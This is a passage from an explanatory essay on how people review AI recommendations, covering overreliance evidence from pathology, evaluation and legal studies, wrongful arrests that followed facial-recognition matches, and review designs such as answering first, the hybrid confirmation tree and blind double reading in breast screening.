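She may still have been right to move her estimate toward the AI's. If she and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, she does best by averaging the two estimates, which cuts her typical error by 29 percent. But half of her new estimate comes from the AI, which makes her a worse check on it. The correlation between her errors and the AI's rises from zero to about 0.7, on a scale where 1 means they always err together.

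People usually follow advice less than this. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30 percent of the way towards someone else's answer, but also a study in which family doctors gave an algorithm's cancer-risk estimates a weight of 0.54. The ChatBench workers, too, gave GPT-4o far less weight than its record justified. Reviewers who ignore good advice stay more independent, but they also make mistakes that the advice would have prevented.

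### Twenty-eight pathology experts

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the set. The estimates came from a real AI model that was very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest.

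The mean weight of advice was 0.51 overall, 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it, so experts relied on the AI a little more when hurried. More experienced participants relied on it less. The AI also made participants more confident, and the more confident they felt while using it, the closer they stayed to its answer.

The 0.51 probably overstates the AI's influence. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the formula that ignores direction, so an expert who went from 20 to 10 when the AI said 40 would score 0.25 instead of the standard −0.5. This version also counts any change as a response to the AI, but people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, two weeks apart. The experiment had no control group that judged the images twice without help, which would have shown how much of the movement was ordinary inconsistency.

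A second analysis, which took account of direction, put the weight of the AI's estimate at 0.44 and that of the expert's own first estimate at 0.55. When the AI was further from the truth than the expert had been, its weight fell to 0.30. The experts could apparently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still gave the bad advice some weight.

Rosbach and colleagues used the 25 percent line to judge whether an answer was correct, and counted how often an expert who had been right switched to the AI's wrong answer. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7 percent. The 560 include many cases in which the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these switches more common (there were 19 with the time limit and 19 without), but it made the errors larger. The experts' estimates in these cases were on average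 28 points from the truth with the time limit and 19 points without it.

The AI nevertheless reduced the average error in the estimates from 13.6 points to 11.7, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. But when experts switched to the AI's answer on whether a sample qualified for the DNA test, 38 switches introduced a mistake and only 29 corrected one. An AI could therefore improve a laboratory's average estimate while leading its experts to abandon more correct decisions than wrong ones.

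### What reviewers catch, and what stops them looking

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how the design of a review affects the mistakes people catch. They paid 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. On each screen, workers saw a table and a figure "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment compares ways of reviewing an AI's answers and does not show how the workers would have done without them.

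Half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than workers who only had to click, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the other group, although the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra work of rejecting a suggestion thus changed how often people agreed with the AI without clearly changing how often they were right. The manager in the benefit office who wants a written defence of every rejection is creating the same imbalance. If the form required equal work to confirm a suggestion, agreeing would no longer be easier.

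The workers' performance also varied with their attitudes to AI, which about 1,200 of them had reported in a questionnaire a week earlier. Those who distrusted AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. People who liked AI missed more errors. This correlation doesn't show that making a trusting reviewer more sceptical would improve her work. But an office that lets enthusiasts for its new tool volunteer as reviewers may be choosing the wrong people.

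Many organizations rely on warnings that the AI can make mistakes. Beck and colleagues tested something similar to a written warning by giving half the workers three wrong suggestions at the start. Those workers did no better on the remaining tables than workers whose first three suggestions were all correct, though they may not have noticed the early errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers also made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence.

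Greater care could have helped with only some of the errors. A warning might make a worker recheck a digit, but it will not teach her the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Workers caught 82 percent of wrong digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong row or year. They caught only 31 percent of figures that were in the right place but broke those rules, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

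### When the AI gives its reasons

Explanations seem a better remedy, because they let a reviewer look for flaws in the AI's reasons. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a competition for health projects run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them with ties to MIT Solve and most of the others students, were asked to decide which of 48 real proposals should go forward. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 and rejecting 28. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a recommendation alone, and a recommendation with a written rationale.

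| | No recommendation | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when the AI said "pass" | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when the AI said "reject" | 38% | 60% | 65% |

The first column, which shows how often evaluators agreed with the AI without seeing its answer, is the most useful, and most offices do not have this figure for their own reviewers. An organization that knew only that its staff agreed with the AI 75 percent of the time might take this for strong support, although they would have agreed 54 percent of the time without seeing its answer. The AI may have influenced even the 54 percent, since evaluators in every condition could apparently open an AI-written summary of the proposal.

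These figures also give a rough estimate of the copying rate. Assuming the evaluators copied some of the AI's rejections and judged the other proposals as they would have alone, the agreement in the table implies that they copied about 35 percent of the rejections when the AI gave only a recommendation and 44 percent when it also gave a rationale. In the invented benefit office, copying at those rates would cut the likelihood ratio of a caseworker's confirmation from 5.7 to 2 or slightly less. Some evaluators no doubt changed their minds because the AI pointed out a real weakness, which is better than copying, but their agreement would still depend on what the AI told them.

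On matters of opinion, such as whether a proposal was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. On factual criteria, such as whether a prototype existed, the reasons had no significant effect. Evaluators with ties to MIT Solve responded much like the others.

The extra agreement that rationales produce has not been shown to improve decisions. The team's second paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that evaluators did better with either form of AI help than without it, but that adding rationales did not improve on bare recommendations. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version finds that bare recommendations improved decisions and that recommendations with rationales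 did not. Evaluators who read the rationales more often followed the AI in rejecting proposals that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. The versions differ on whether a rationale cancels the benefit of the recommendation or merely adds nothing to it, but neither gives an organization much reason to include one.

In another experiment, summarized by ScienceToStartup, written explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, whether these were right or wrong, and had no meaningful effect on accuracy. A larger study of skin diseases, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, included lay people and doctors. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lay people's diagnoses improved, but largely because they deferred to the AI. They trusted its written explanations whether these were right or wrong, and found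 vague ones more convincing. The MIT article reports that wrong answers did not mislead the clinicians, but Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, reports that the effect faded sharply with clinical training but did not disappear.

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from radiology. Spitzer and Hendriks (2026) compared several formats for a language model's answers in written test cases. Physicians did 7.2 percent better when the model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave no explanation, and the steps helped them find and correct its mistakes. That improvement only just reached statistical significance, but the format clearly mattered, because physicians did 9.7 percent worse with a list of possible diagnoses than with the step-by-step reasoning.

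These results may differ because reviewers can check some explanations more easily than others. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows fluid in a certain place can look there, but an evaluator who reads that a proposal lacks a convincing vision has nothing comparable to look at, so she is left to judge how well the AI writes. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments varied how easy the explanations were to check. Even a good explanation directs where the reviewer looks, so her agreement still depends partly on the AI.

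### Better decisions in Los Angeles

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes an assistant that gives reasons a reviewer can check. A company that has bought someone's unpaid debt must meet several legal requirements before a court in Los Angeles can rule against a debtor who has not replied. The assistant assesses whether the company has met each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. The reviewer can click on a quotation to see it highlighted in the original filing.

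The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant judged about 94 percent of the requirements correctly and worked 26 percent faster than those without it, who judged 88 percent correctly. The assistant helped most when students had to search many pages for a fact, such as the date of the debtor's last payment.

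That improvement does not show that the students checked the assistant's work. The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements, so a student who copied every recommendation would have beaten them too. The assisted students did catch most of the assistant's errors, which is better evidence of checking. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, although differences that small could be due to chance.

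A quotation makes it easy to check what the assistant found, but helps less with what it missed. Most of the students' improvement came from rejecting fewer valid filings. In the 19 cases where the company had not properly proved the debtor's address, assisted students spotted the defect 63 percent of the time and unaided students 68 percent, a difference of one case. Both groups caught half of the six cases with a gap in the record of who had owned the debt. But assisted students caught 94 percent of the 18 cases where a company asked for more money than it had originally claimed, while unaided students caught 61 percent.

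A court deciding whether to adopt such an assistant should compare it with the review it has now. Court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on a case. The court had granted all 92 requests in one sample, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. A debtor there would probably be better off with a reviewer who relies on the assistant. The researchers plan a year-long trial at the court, which should show whether experienced staff keep catching the assistant's errors once they are used to it.

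### Committing to an answer first

Another remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the skin-disease findings suggest this might reduce overreliance. The idea is sensible, but it may not protect the final answer very well. The pathology experts had all given an estimate before they saw the AI's, and they still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 38 times. Many had probably forgotten their first estimates after the two-week gap, which may have weakened their commitment. But the ChatBench workers who answered each question just before they discussed it with the chatbot still usually followed GPT-4o when they disagreed with it. Neither result shows whether people would have followed the AI more often without committing first, because the pathology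 experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first and the ChatBench result covers only workers who had already answered alone.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's could also make people stubborn. A doctor who has written down a wrong diagnosis may stick to it even when the AI gives the right one. The patient would then have been better off if the doctor had seen the AI's answer at the start.

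The stronger argument for the practice is that it preserves the first answer, as sequential unmasking does. The pathologist who moved from 20 percent to 30 percent may have improved her estimate, and the laboratory can use the revised figure to decide whether to run the DNA test. But to find out whether she and the AI agreed, it should use the 20 percent, which she gave before seeing the AI's answer. If the laboratory keeps only her final answer, it can't recover the first by asking her afterwards what she would have said.

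## When the AI chooses what the witness sees: police facial recognition

Recording a reviewer's first answer keeps it separate from the AI's, but the AI still chooses what she looks at. That choice helped mislead the examiners who matched Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint to the one from Madrid. In police facial recognition, it can also mislead an eyewitness who has never heard of the software.

### From the search to the lineup

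A detective starts with a picture of the culprit, called the *probe image*, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into measurements, compares them with those of every face in a database of arrest photographs or driving licences, and returns the most similar faces. An examiner looks through these candidates and passes one name to the detective as a lead. The detective may then put that person's photograph among five others, known as *fillers*, and ask a witness whether she recognizes anyone.

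If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is innocent, but the software may still return the people who look most like him. As with fingerprints, a bigger database will usually contain closer lookalikes. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like the culprit to fool a witness. If a detective traced the wrong man through a misread number plate, that man would almost never be one of these lookalikes. But a database of five million faces would contain about fifty of them, and the software is designed to find them.

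The detective picks the fillers to match a general description of the culprit, such as his age, race and build. The lineup therefore contains one face that software chose because it closely resembles the culprit and five that only roughly resemble him. If the witness picks the face that best matches her memory, she will tend to pick the software's candidate whether or not he is guilty.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a witness picks the culprit from 60 percent of the lineups that include him, and picks someone from 48 percent of the lineups that don't. If detectives found an innocent suspect through a number plate, he should look no more like the culprit than the five fillers do, so the witness would pick him about a sixth of the time that they pick anyone, or in 8 percent of lineups. A pick would then have a likelihood ratio of 7.5 (60 percent against 8). But if the software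 found him because he resembles the culprit, the witness might pick him in 40 percent of lineups, and the ratio would fall to 1.5. If the suspect had an even chance of being guilty before the lineup, a pick would raise the probability of guilt to 88 percent in the first case and only 60 percent in the second.

Hiding the match from the witness does not restore the higher ratio. Hasel and Kassin's witnesses changed their identifications because someone told them about a confession, so withholding that information would have protected them. Facial recognition software influences the witness through the photograph itself. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect can't hint at the answer, but the suspect still looks more like the culprit than anyone else on the page.

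Using closer lookalikes as fillers would help somewhat. If all six faces resembled the culprit equally, an innocent suspect would again get only a sixth of the mistaken picks. But the witness would also find it harder to recognize the culprit when he was in the lineup, so the witness's ratio might not improve much. Taking fillers from the software's own list of candidates would be risky because one of them might be guilty.

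### Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Months later, an examiner with the Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's security footage through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. Detroit detectives put his picture in a lineup, and a contractor who handled loss prevention for the shop picked him.

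The contractor had not been in the shop during the theft and knew the thief only from the footage. The lineup therefore tested whether Williams looked like the man on the video, which the software had already assessed. She was using the same evidence as the software to judge a suspect it had chosen. A shop assistant who had served the thief could at least have compared Williams with her own memory of him.

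Police arrested Williams in January 2020 outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning, a detective showed him a still of the thief. Williams held it beside his face and said it wasn't him. One detective said the computer must have got it wrong, but the police didn't release him until that evening. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

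The Detroit officer responsible for arresting Williams and another innocent man, Michael Oliver, had received a warning that the search result was "only an investigative lead" and that further investigation had to establish any connection to the crime. The American Civil Liberties Union of Maryland quotes the warning in a letter to the Maryland State Police. The officer could easily have thought that the lineup counted as further investigation.

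### Porcha Woodruff

Detroit police made a similar mistake in 2023, but with a better witness. The victim of an armed robbery and carjacking had spent time with a woman before the crime. Police ran a picture of a woman from petrol-station footage through facial recognition software, which returned an eight-year-old police photograph of Porcha Woodruff. The victim then picked Woodruff from a lineup.

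Unlike the Shinola contractor, the victim had met the woman the police were looking for, so his memory was evidence that the software did not have. But the software had selected the face used to test his memory, and he was likely to identify that face as hers.

Woodruff was eight months pregnant and getting her children ready for school when officers came to arrest her that February. She was held for about eleven hours, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. The ACLU of Maryland points out that the surveillance footage and witness interviews would easily have shown that the culprit was not visibly pregnant. Pregnancy would have been a good check because the software had compared faces, and women with similar faces need not both be pregnant. But the only further step the police took was the lineup.

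Woodruff sued, and a federal judge in Michigan dismissed her case in August 2025. A suit for false arrest generally fails if the officer had *probable cause*, or reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime. Federal courts in the region usually accept an eyewitness's identification as probable cause unless the officer had reason to doubt it. That rule makes sense when police found the suspect by other means, but it gives the identification too much weight when software chose the suspect by her face. An officer who does not understand selection dependence may see no reason to doubt the identification.

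### Robert Dillon, Angela Lipps and others

Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, has sued over his arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, police obtained the warrant using only a facial recognition match from grainy images and the statement of a restaurant employee who picked him from a lineup. The ACLU of Florida, which represents Dillon with the national ACLU, argues that when a lineup is built around such a match, the other people in it "necessarily look less like the suspect". Prosecutors have dropped the charges, but Dillon's claims against the police remain allegations.

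Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, accused her of bank fraud there. According to press accounts, facial recognition software suggested her, and a detective then compared the suspect with her driving licence and social media pictures and thought that her face, build and hair matched. Her lawyer later produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped the charges. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Fargo now faces a lawsuit over an arrest linked to a match.

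An investigator at SunTrust bank made a similar check in the case of Kimberlee Williams (no relation to the Detroit man), after a customer lost money to an impostor in Maryland. In a memo quoted in a letter from the ACLU (2026), the investigator wrote that facial recognition software "suggested" Williams and that comparing arrest photographs with the bank's footage "resulted in the identification". The investigator knew whom the software had suggested and compared the same kind of evidence the software had used. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

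Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* counts her as the fourteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongly arrested after a false match. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many arrests followed correct matches. The count probably also misses people, since police seldom disclose that they used the software, according to the headline of a *Washington Post* investigation cited in a brief by the ACLU (2024) in Woodruff's case. Someone who can't prove where he was may never learn that software picked him out.

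### Detroit's rules after the settlement

Williams's suit ended in June 2024 with a settlement that changed Detroit's police rules. The terms are in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). The city admitted no liability. Its new directives allow a face search only in investigations of homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion, so police could not run one for a shop theft like the one at Shinola.

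Detroit now has two rules that address selection dependence. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence beyond the facial recognition match provides an "independent basis" for believing that the suspect committed the crime. Police also may not make an arrest or request a warrant based only on a match and a lineup identification. They need "additional independent reliable evidence".

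The second rule matters more. Suppose phone records place a suspect near a robbery, so a supervisor approves a lineup. The phone records justify more confidence that he is guilty. But if he is innocent, the software still chose him because he looks like the robber, and the witness is still likely to pick him, so her identification has the same low likelihood ratio as before.

Several smaller rules improve the lineup itself. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, which would have excluded the Shinola contractor. The officer must show the photographs one at a time, without knowing who the suspect is. Nobody may tell the witness about the software. The lineup may not contain an image derived from facial recognition, but this rule does not seem to stop police from using another photograph of the same person, who would look just as much like the culprit.

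Detroit's form for recording further investigation lists DNA matches, fingerprint hits, phone records, social media warrants and witness statements. A busy supervisor could tick the witness box whether or not the witness was an independent source. A neighbour who saw the robbery and, before anyone ran a search, named a man she had known for years would be an excellent independent source, but a stranger who said "that's him" after seeing the lineup would not. The directive rules out relying on the stranger's identification alone, so the supervisor should ask how each witness came to name the suspect.

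The police must also disclose when the matching photograph was taken and whether the database holds other pictures of the same person. If the database holds four recent photographs of a man but the software returned only an old one, this counts against the match, because the real culprit should usually resemble the probe image in more than one picture.

The settlement required Detroit to audit arrests and warrants that followed matches, going back to February 2017, when the log began. Auditors had to identify the independent evidence in each case and notify prosecutors where there was none. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan can enforce the settlement for four years, during which the police may not propose weakening the new protections.

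### The second examiner

Before a lead reaches a detective, the Detroit examiner who found it must "corroborate this lead with at least one other examiner" and a supervisor. All three then sign off. The European Union's AI Act also relies on two people to confirm some biometric matches. The value of Detroit's three signatures depends on what the second and third people know.

The directive does not require the examiners to work blind, and its wording suggests that they don't, since an examiner who has to corroborate a particular lead presumably knows which candidate her colleague chose. The lead report shows the probe image and that candidate's picture side by side, and has a space for a "peer reviewer". Oddly, Detroit's lineup rules require that the officer showing photographs to a witness not know who the suspect is, but the city does not extend the same precaution to the experts who decide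 whether he becomes a suspect.

A second examiner can still be useful, since she may notice that the probe image is too blurred to use or that the ears are different. But choosing from such lists is hard even for people who do it for a living. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues (2015) asked people to find a target in lists of similar faces that software had selected from a passport database. Students made errors more than half the time with adult faces, and passport officers who used the system at work did no better. Specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points.

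Even a blind second examiner would be looking at faces that the software chose for their similarity, just as the fingerprint verifiers looked at prints chosen that way. If Detroit used "corroborate" as courts do in accomplice cases, the examiners would be checking the lead, and the detective would have to corroborate it.

### Maryland's "independently obtained evidence"

Under a 2024 Maryland statute, police may not rely on a facial recognition match alone to establish probable cause or identify someone. They must also have "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification". The law also requires the state police to write a model policy, which local forces must follow to use the technology.

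The provision does not define independently obtained evidence. A detective could argue that a lineup qualifies because the witness is a separate person with her own memory. The ACLU of Maryland argues that it does not, because a false match puts an innocent lookalike in front of the witness. In six wrongful arrests described in its letter, including those of Williams and Woodruff, police obtained a warrant based solely on a false match and a mistaken identification by a person. The ACLU also quotes Henry Perritt, whose 2021 article partly defends the technology, on the risk that the witness's corroboration is "so closely tied to the computerized face-recognition match that it lacks independence". It asks Maryland to adopt Detroit's rules on arrests and lineups.

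A lineup after a match can add some evidence, so the ACLU, which is an advocate, slightly overstates its case if it means that one never does. A witness who rejects the software's candidate gives the police a good reason to doubt the match, since she was unusually likely to pick him, and a witness who picks him may add a little support for it. But the statute requires evidence "establishing" probable cause or identity, and a ratio near 1.5 is a poor basis for that.

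The ACLU's reading also fits the word "obtained". The witness had her memory before the search, but the police obtained her identification of this man by showing her the software's candidate. If she had described a scar before the search, and the man had one in the same place, the scar would be independent evidence, provided the probe image did not show it.

### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio continue his suit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence. Osorio went to jail on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He accuses Kilmer of relying solely on facial recognition. Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech reports that Meredith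 also saw "good reason" to believe Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

The ruling came early in the case, on Kilmer's request to dismiss the suit. At that stage, a judge normally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no jury has heard the evidence. Meredith also refused him *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from suits unless they violated clearly established law, but he may be able to raise it again later.

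Because Osorio alleges that there was no corroboration, Meredith did not have to decide what would have counted. Kilmer could have shown a bank employee a lineup or asked a colleague to look at the two pictures. If a court accepted either as corroboration, the ruling would do little to protect the next person in Osorio's position. Woodruff's failed suit suggests that a court might, since the police in her case had a lineup identification as well as a match. A trial judge's decision also doesn't bind other courts.

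### What a lead is good for

The police have a reasonable case for using matches as leads, because they may otherwise have no way to identify the person in a blurred still. If checking a candidate takes an hour and doesn't involve arresting him, the software can be worth using even if most of its candidates are innocent. Detroit's police chief, James White, blamed poor investigative work for Woodruff's arrest, and he had a point, since the match didn't require anyone to skip the other checks.

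A murder case in Cleveland shows how a facial recognition lead might help police find other evidence. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that software returned several possible matches for a man in footage from a convenience store, including Qeyeon Tolbert. Even a correct match would have shown only that Tolbert was the man in the store. Police searched his home and found a gun that they claimed was the murder weapon. If they are right, the gun is much better evidence than a lineup, because looking like the man in the store would not put the weapon in Tolbert's home.

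The police had not told the judge who issued the search warrant that they had used facial recognition. A court suppressed the evidence, and prosecutors appealed. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) compares a match to an anonymous tip, which is not enough for probable cause by itself.

The comparison also helps show what kind of support a match needs. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Officers found him and the gun, but the U.S. Supreme Court held the search unlawful. Finding a man who fit the description confirmed that the caller could describe someone, but not that the caller knew about a hidden gun. A lineup after a match has much the same weakness, because it mainly confirms that the suspect looks like the culprit.

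A detective can test a piece of evidence by asking whether it would be different for the culprit and for an innocent man with the same face. Phone location data usually would be, as would a payment record, a work rota or the alibi that cleared Osorio. In Dillon's case, police allegedly did not check the restaurant's ordering records or his phone records, according to News From The States. But the fact that a suspect lives in the right city proves very little, since thousands of innocent people live there too.

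A fingerprint hit can strongly support a face match, even though it also comes from a computer search. Mayfield's fingerprint resembled Daoud's, but there was no reason to expect that his face would. If a face search and a fingerprint search separately lead to the same man, he would have to resemble the culprit in two unrelated ways to be innocent. The two searches are separate only if the fingerprint examiner doesn't know about the face match and the police didn't pick the fingerprint candidate because of it.

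Detectives also have to report checks that favour the suspect. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that police searched number-plate records and found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the crime, but left this out of the warrant application. The result would not have proved his innocence, since he could have travelled in someone else's car. But a judge who saw only the match and the lineup could not have known that an independent check had failed to support them.

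## Procedures that keep the human judgment separate

If Detroit's second examiner did not know the first examiner's conclusion, her agreement would be better evidence. Organizations that combine a person with an AI can also choose what each one sees and when, and most use some version of four arrangements.

### Four orders of work

In the first arrangement, the AI advises and the person decides, as when the caseworker in the invented benefit office sees the red banner before she reads Ms Doyle's file. This needs only one person. But the log records only the answer she gave after seeing the tool's answer, so only disagreement with the tool suggests that she judged the claim herself.

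In the second procedure, the caseworker answers first, then sees the tool's answer and may revise her own. If the software locks her first answer, the office has a record of her judgment from before she saw the tool's, as with sequential unmasking. *From Evidence to Decision* reports that this order reduces reliance on wrong recommendations. It may also add little time. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared answering first with seeing the tool's answer first among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, and found that asking for a provisional answer did not lengthen the task. A busy caseworker may enter any answer just to see the tool's, and first answers that take five seconds would be a warning sign of this.

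In the third arrangement, the caseworker and the tool answer separately, without access to each other's answers. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second caseworker who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The log holds two answers for each claim, plus a third if they disagreed.

The fourth procedure uses two people and treats the AI as a third reader. Each answers without seeing the others' answers, and any case that at least one of them flags goes to a discussion. The log records each reader's initial answer, so the office can work out how often any two of them make the same mistake. In the discussion, the participants usually see all three answers, and the decision they reach is not independent of any of the readers.

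None of these arrangements removes the overlap when everyone reads the same misleading bank statement.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call the third arrangement the *hybrid confirmation tree*. Its accuracy is easy to work out if there are two possible answers and the errors are unrelated. Let p_H be the probability that a person is right and p_A the probability that the AI is right. The final decision can be right in three ways:

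- The first person and the AI are both right: p_H × p_A
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker is right: p_H × (1 − p_A) × p_H
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the tie-breaker is right: (1 − p_H) × p_A × p_H

The tree's accuracy is the sum of the three. Suppose each person is right 80 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent.

| First person | AI | Share of cases | What happens next | Right in the end |
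|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72% | Decision stands | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | Tie-breaker decides | 6.4% |
| Wrong | Right | 18% | Tie-breaker decides | 14.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | Decision stands | 0% |
| All cases | | 100% | Tie-breaker needed in 26% | 92.8% |

The tree is right in 92.8 percent of cases, more often than either the person or the AI alone. In 2 percent of cases, the person and the AI are both wrong and nobody reviews the case again.

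How reliable the tree's decisions are depends on who agreed. When the first person and the AI agree, they are right 97 percent of the time. When the tie-breaker sides with the AI, the decision is right 90 percent of the time. When two people outvote the AI, they are right only 64 percent of the time, because the AI is the most accurate of the three. If the log records only that a person approved the decision, nobody can tell which of these cases it was.

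The gain depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. Suppose the people are still right 80 percent of the time overall, but each of them is wrong on half of the cases the AI gets wrong. The tree's accuracy then falls to 90 percent, the same as the AI alone, and the share of cases in which the AI and the first person are both wrong rises from 2 to 5 percent. The tie-breaker decides 20 percent of cases instead of 26, and a manager might mistake this drop in disagreements for an improvement. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, concludes more generally that the tree can't beat both the AI and a majority vote of three people when the judgments of people and machines are all highly correlated.

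### How the tree did on real judgments

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on 10 existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. In every dataset, the tree was more accurate than people who received the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and the pooled gain was 4.45 points. The share of cases that needed a tie-breaker ranged from 22 percent for a set of book reviews to 49 percent for spotting fake hotel reviews.

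The gain came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71 percent of these cases, while people who got its advice adopted it in 34 percent. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer in 47 percent of these cases, while people who got its advice rejected it in 80 percent. The tree did better overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time.

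The 47 percent figure is a serious weakness if the second person is meant to catch the AI's mistakes. These tie-breakers had not seen the AI's answer, so they can't have copied it. They must have found the same cases hard, which means their errors were related to the AI's, although the formula assumes they are unrelated. But the 80 percent figure overstates how well the advised people could spot bad advice. They also rejected two thirds of the correct advice that conflicted with their own view, so much of their success against bad advice came from rarely changing their minds.

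That stubbornness may partly reflect how researchers collected the data. In six of the ten datasets, people had already judged the same cases without help, some of them moments before they saw the AI's answer. For those datasets, the comparison is closer to testing the tree against having people answer first than against giving them advice at the start. People who see the AI's answer first might follow it more often, which could help or hurt their accuracy.

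The tree's results are also simulated. Berger and colleagues paired the recorded answers of people who had worked alone and calculated what the tree would have decided, so nobody in these datasets broke a tie. A real tie-breaker would know that the first two had disagreed on every case she received, which might make her more careful or lead her to guess what the AI had said. An office could reduce the guessing by mixing in some cases on which the first two agreed, and this would also catch a few of their shared mistakes.

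The tree fails when people do little better than chance. In the hotel-review task, people working alone were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. By the formula, the tree would be right about 70 percent of the time, far less often than the AI, because a tie-breaker who is nearly guessing rejects many of the AI's correct answers. Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with AI advice that came with explanations or similar help. The tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all three in the hotel-review task.

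### Two readers for every mammogram

These arrangements are easiest to see in breast screening, because European programmes normally have two people read each mammogram. Either reader can propose a *recall*, which means inviting the woman back for more tests. Only some programmes hide the first reader's decision from the second.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used the records of 1.1 million women in England to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who couldn't. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, second readers agreed 74.7 percent of the time if they could see the decision and 69.8 percent if they couldn't. The difference is what we would expect if second readers copied about 16 percent of the recalls and judged the rest as they would have blind. There was no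 sign that they copied decisions not to recall, since they were as likely to propose a recall whether or not they knew that the first reader had seen nothing wrong.

Copying matters here because disagreements go to *arbitration*, in which a third reader or a group decides. If the second reader goes along with a doubtful recall, the woman can miss out on a third opinion. Of the women recalled after arbitration, 22.1 percent had cancer where second readers were blind to the first reader's decision, and 20.6 percent where they were not. The rate of cancer detection did not clearly differ. Blind reading may not explain all of these results, since first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also proposed fewer recalls where the second reader was blind. The centres that chose blind reading may have had better readers.

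The effect of blind reading also depends on what happens after a disagreement. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which every woman about whom the readers disagreed was invited back. Blind reading found 83 percent of cancers, compared with 76 percent for open reading, but it also produced more false alarms. In England, arbitration settled the extra disagreements, and the likely benefit of blind reading was fewer false alarms.

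Even if a clinic's software can hide the first reader's decision from the second, the clinic can't assume that it was hidden. In the English system, the first reader chose whether to hide her decision, and the second could change the setting during her session. Cooper and colleagues could make their comparison only because the software stored the setting each time a reader saved an answer.

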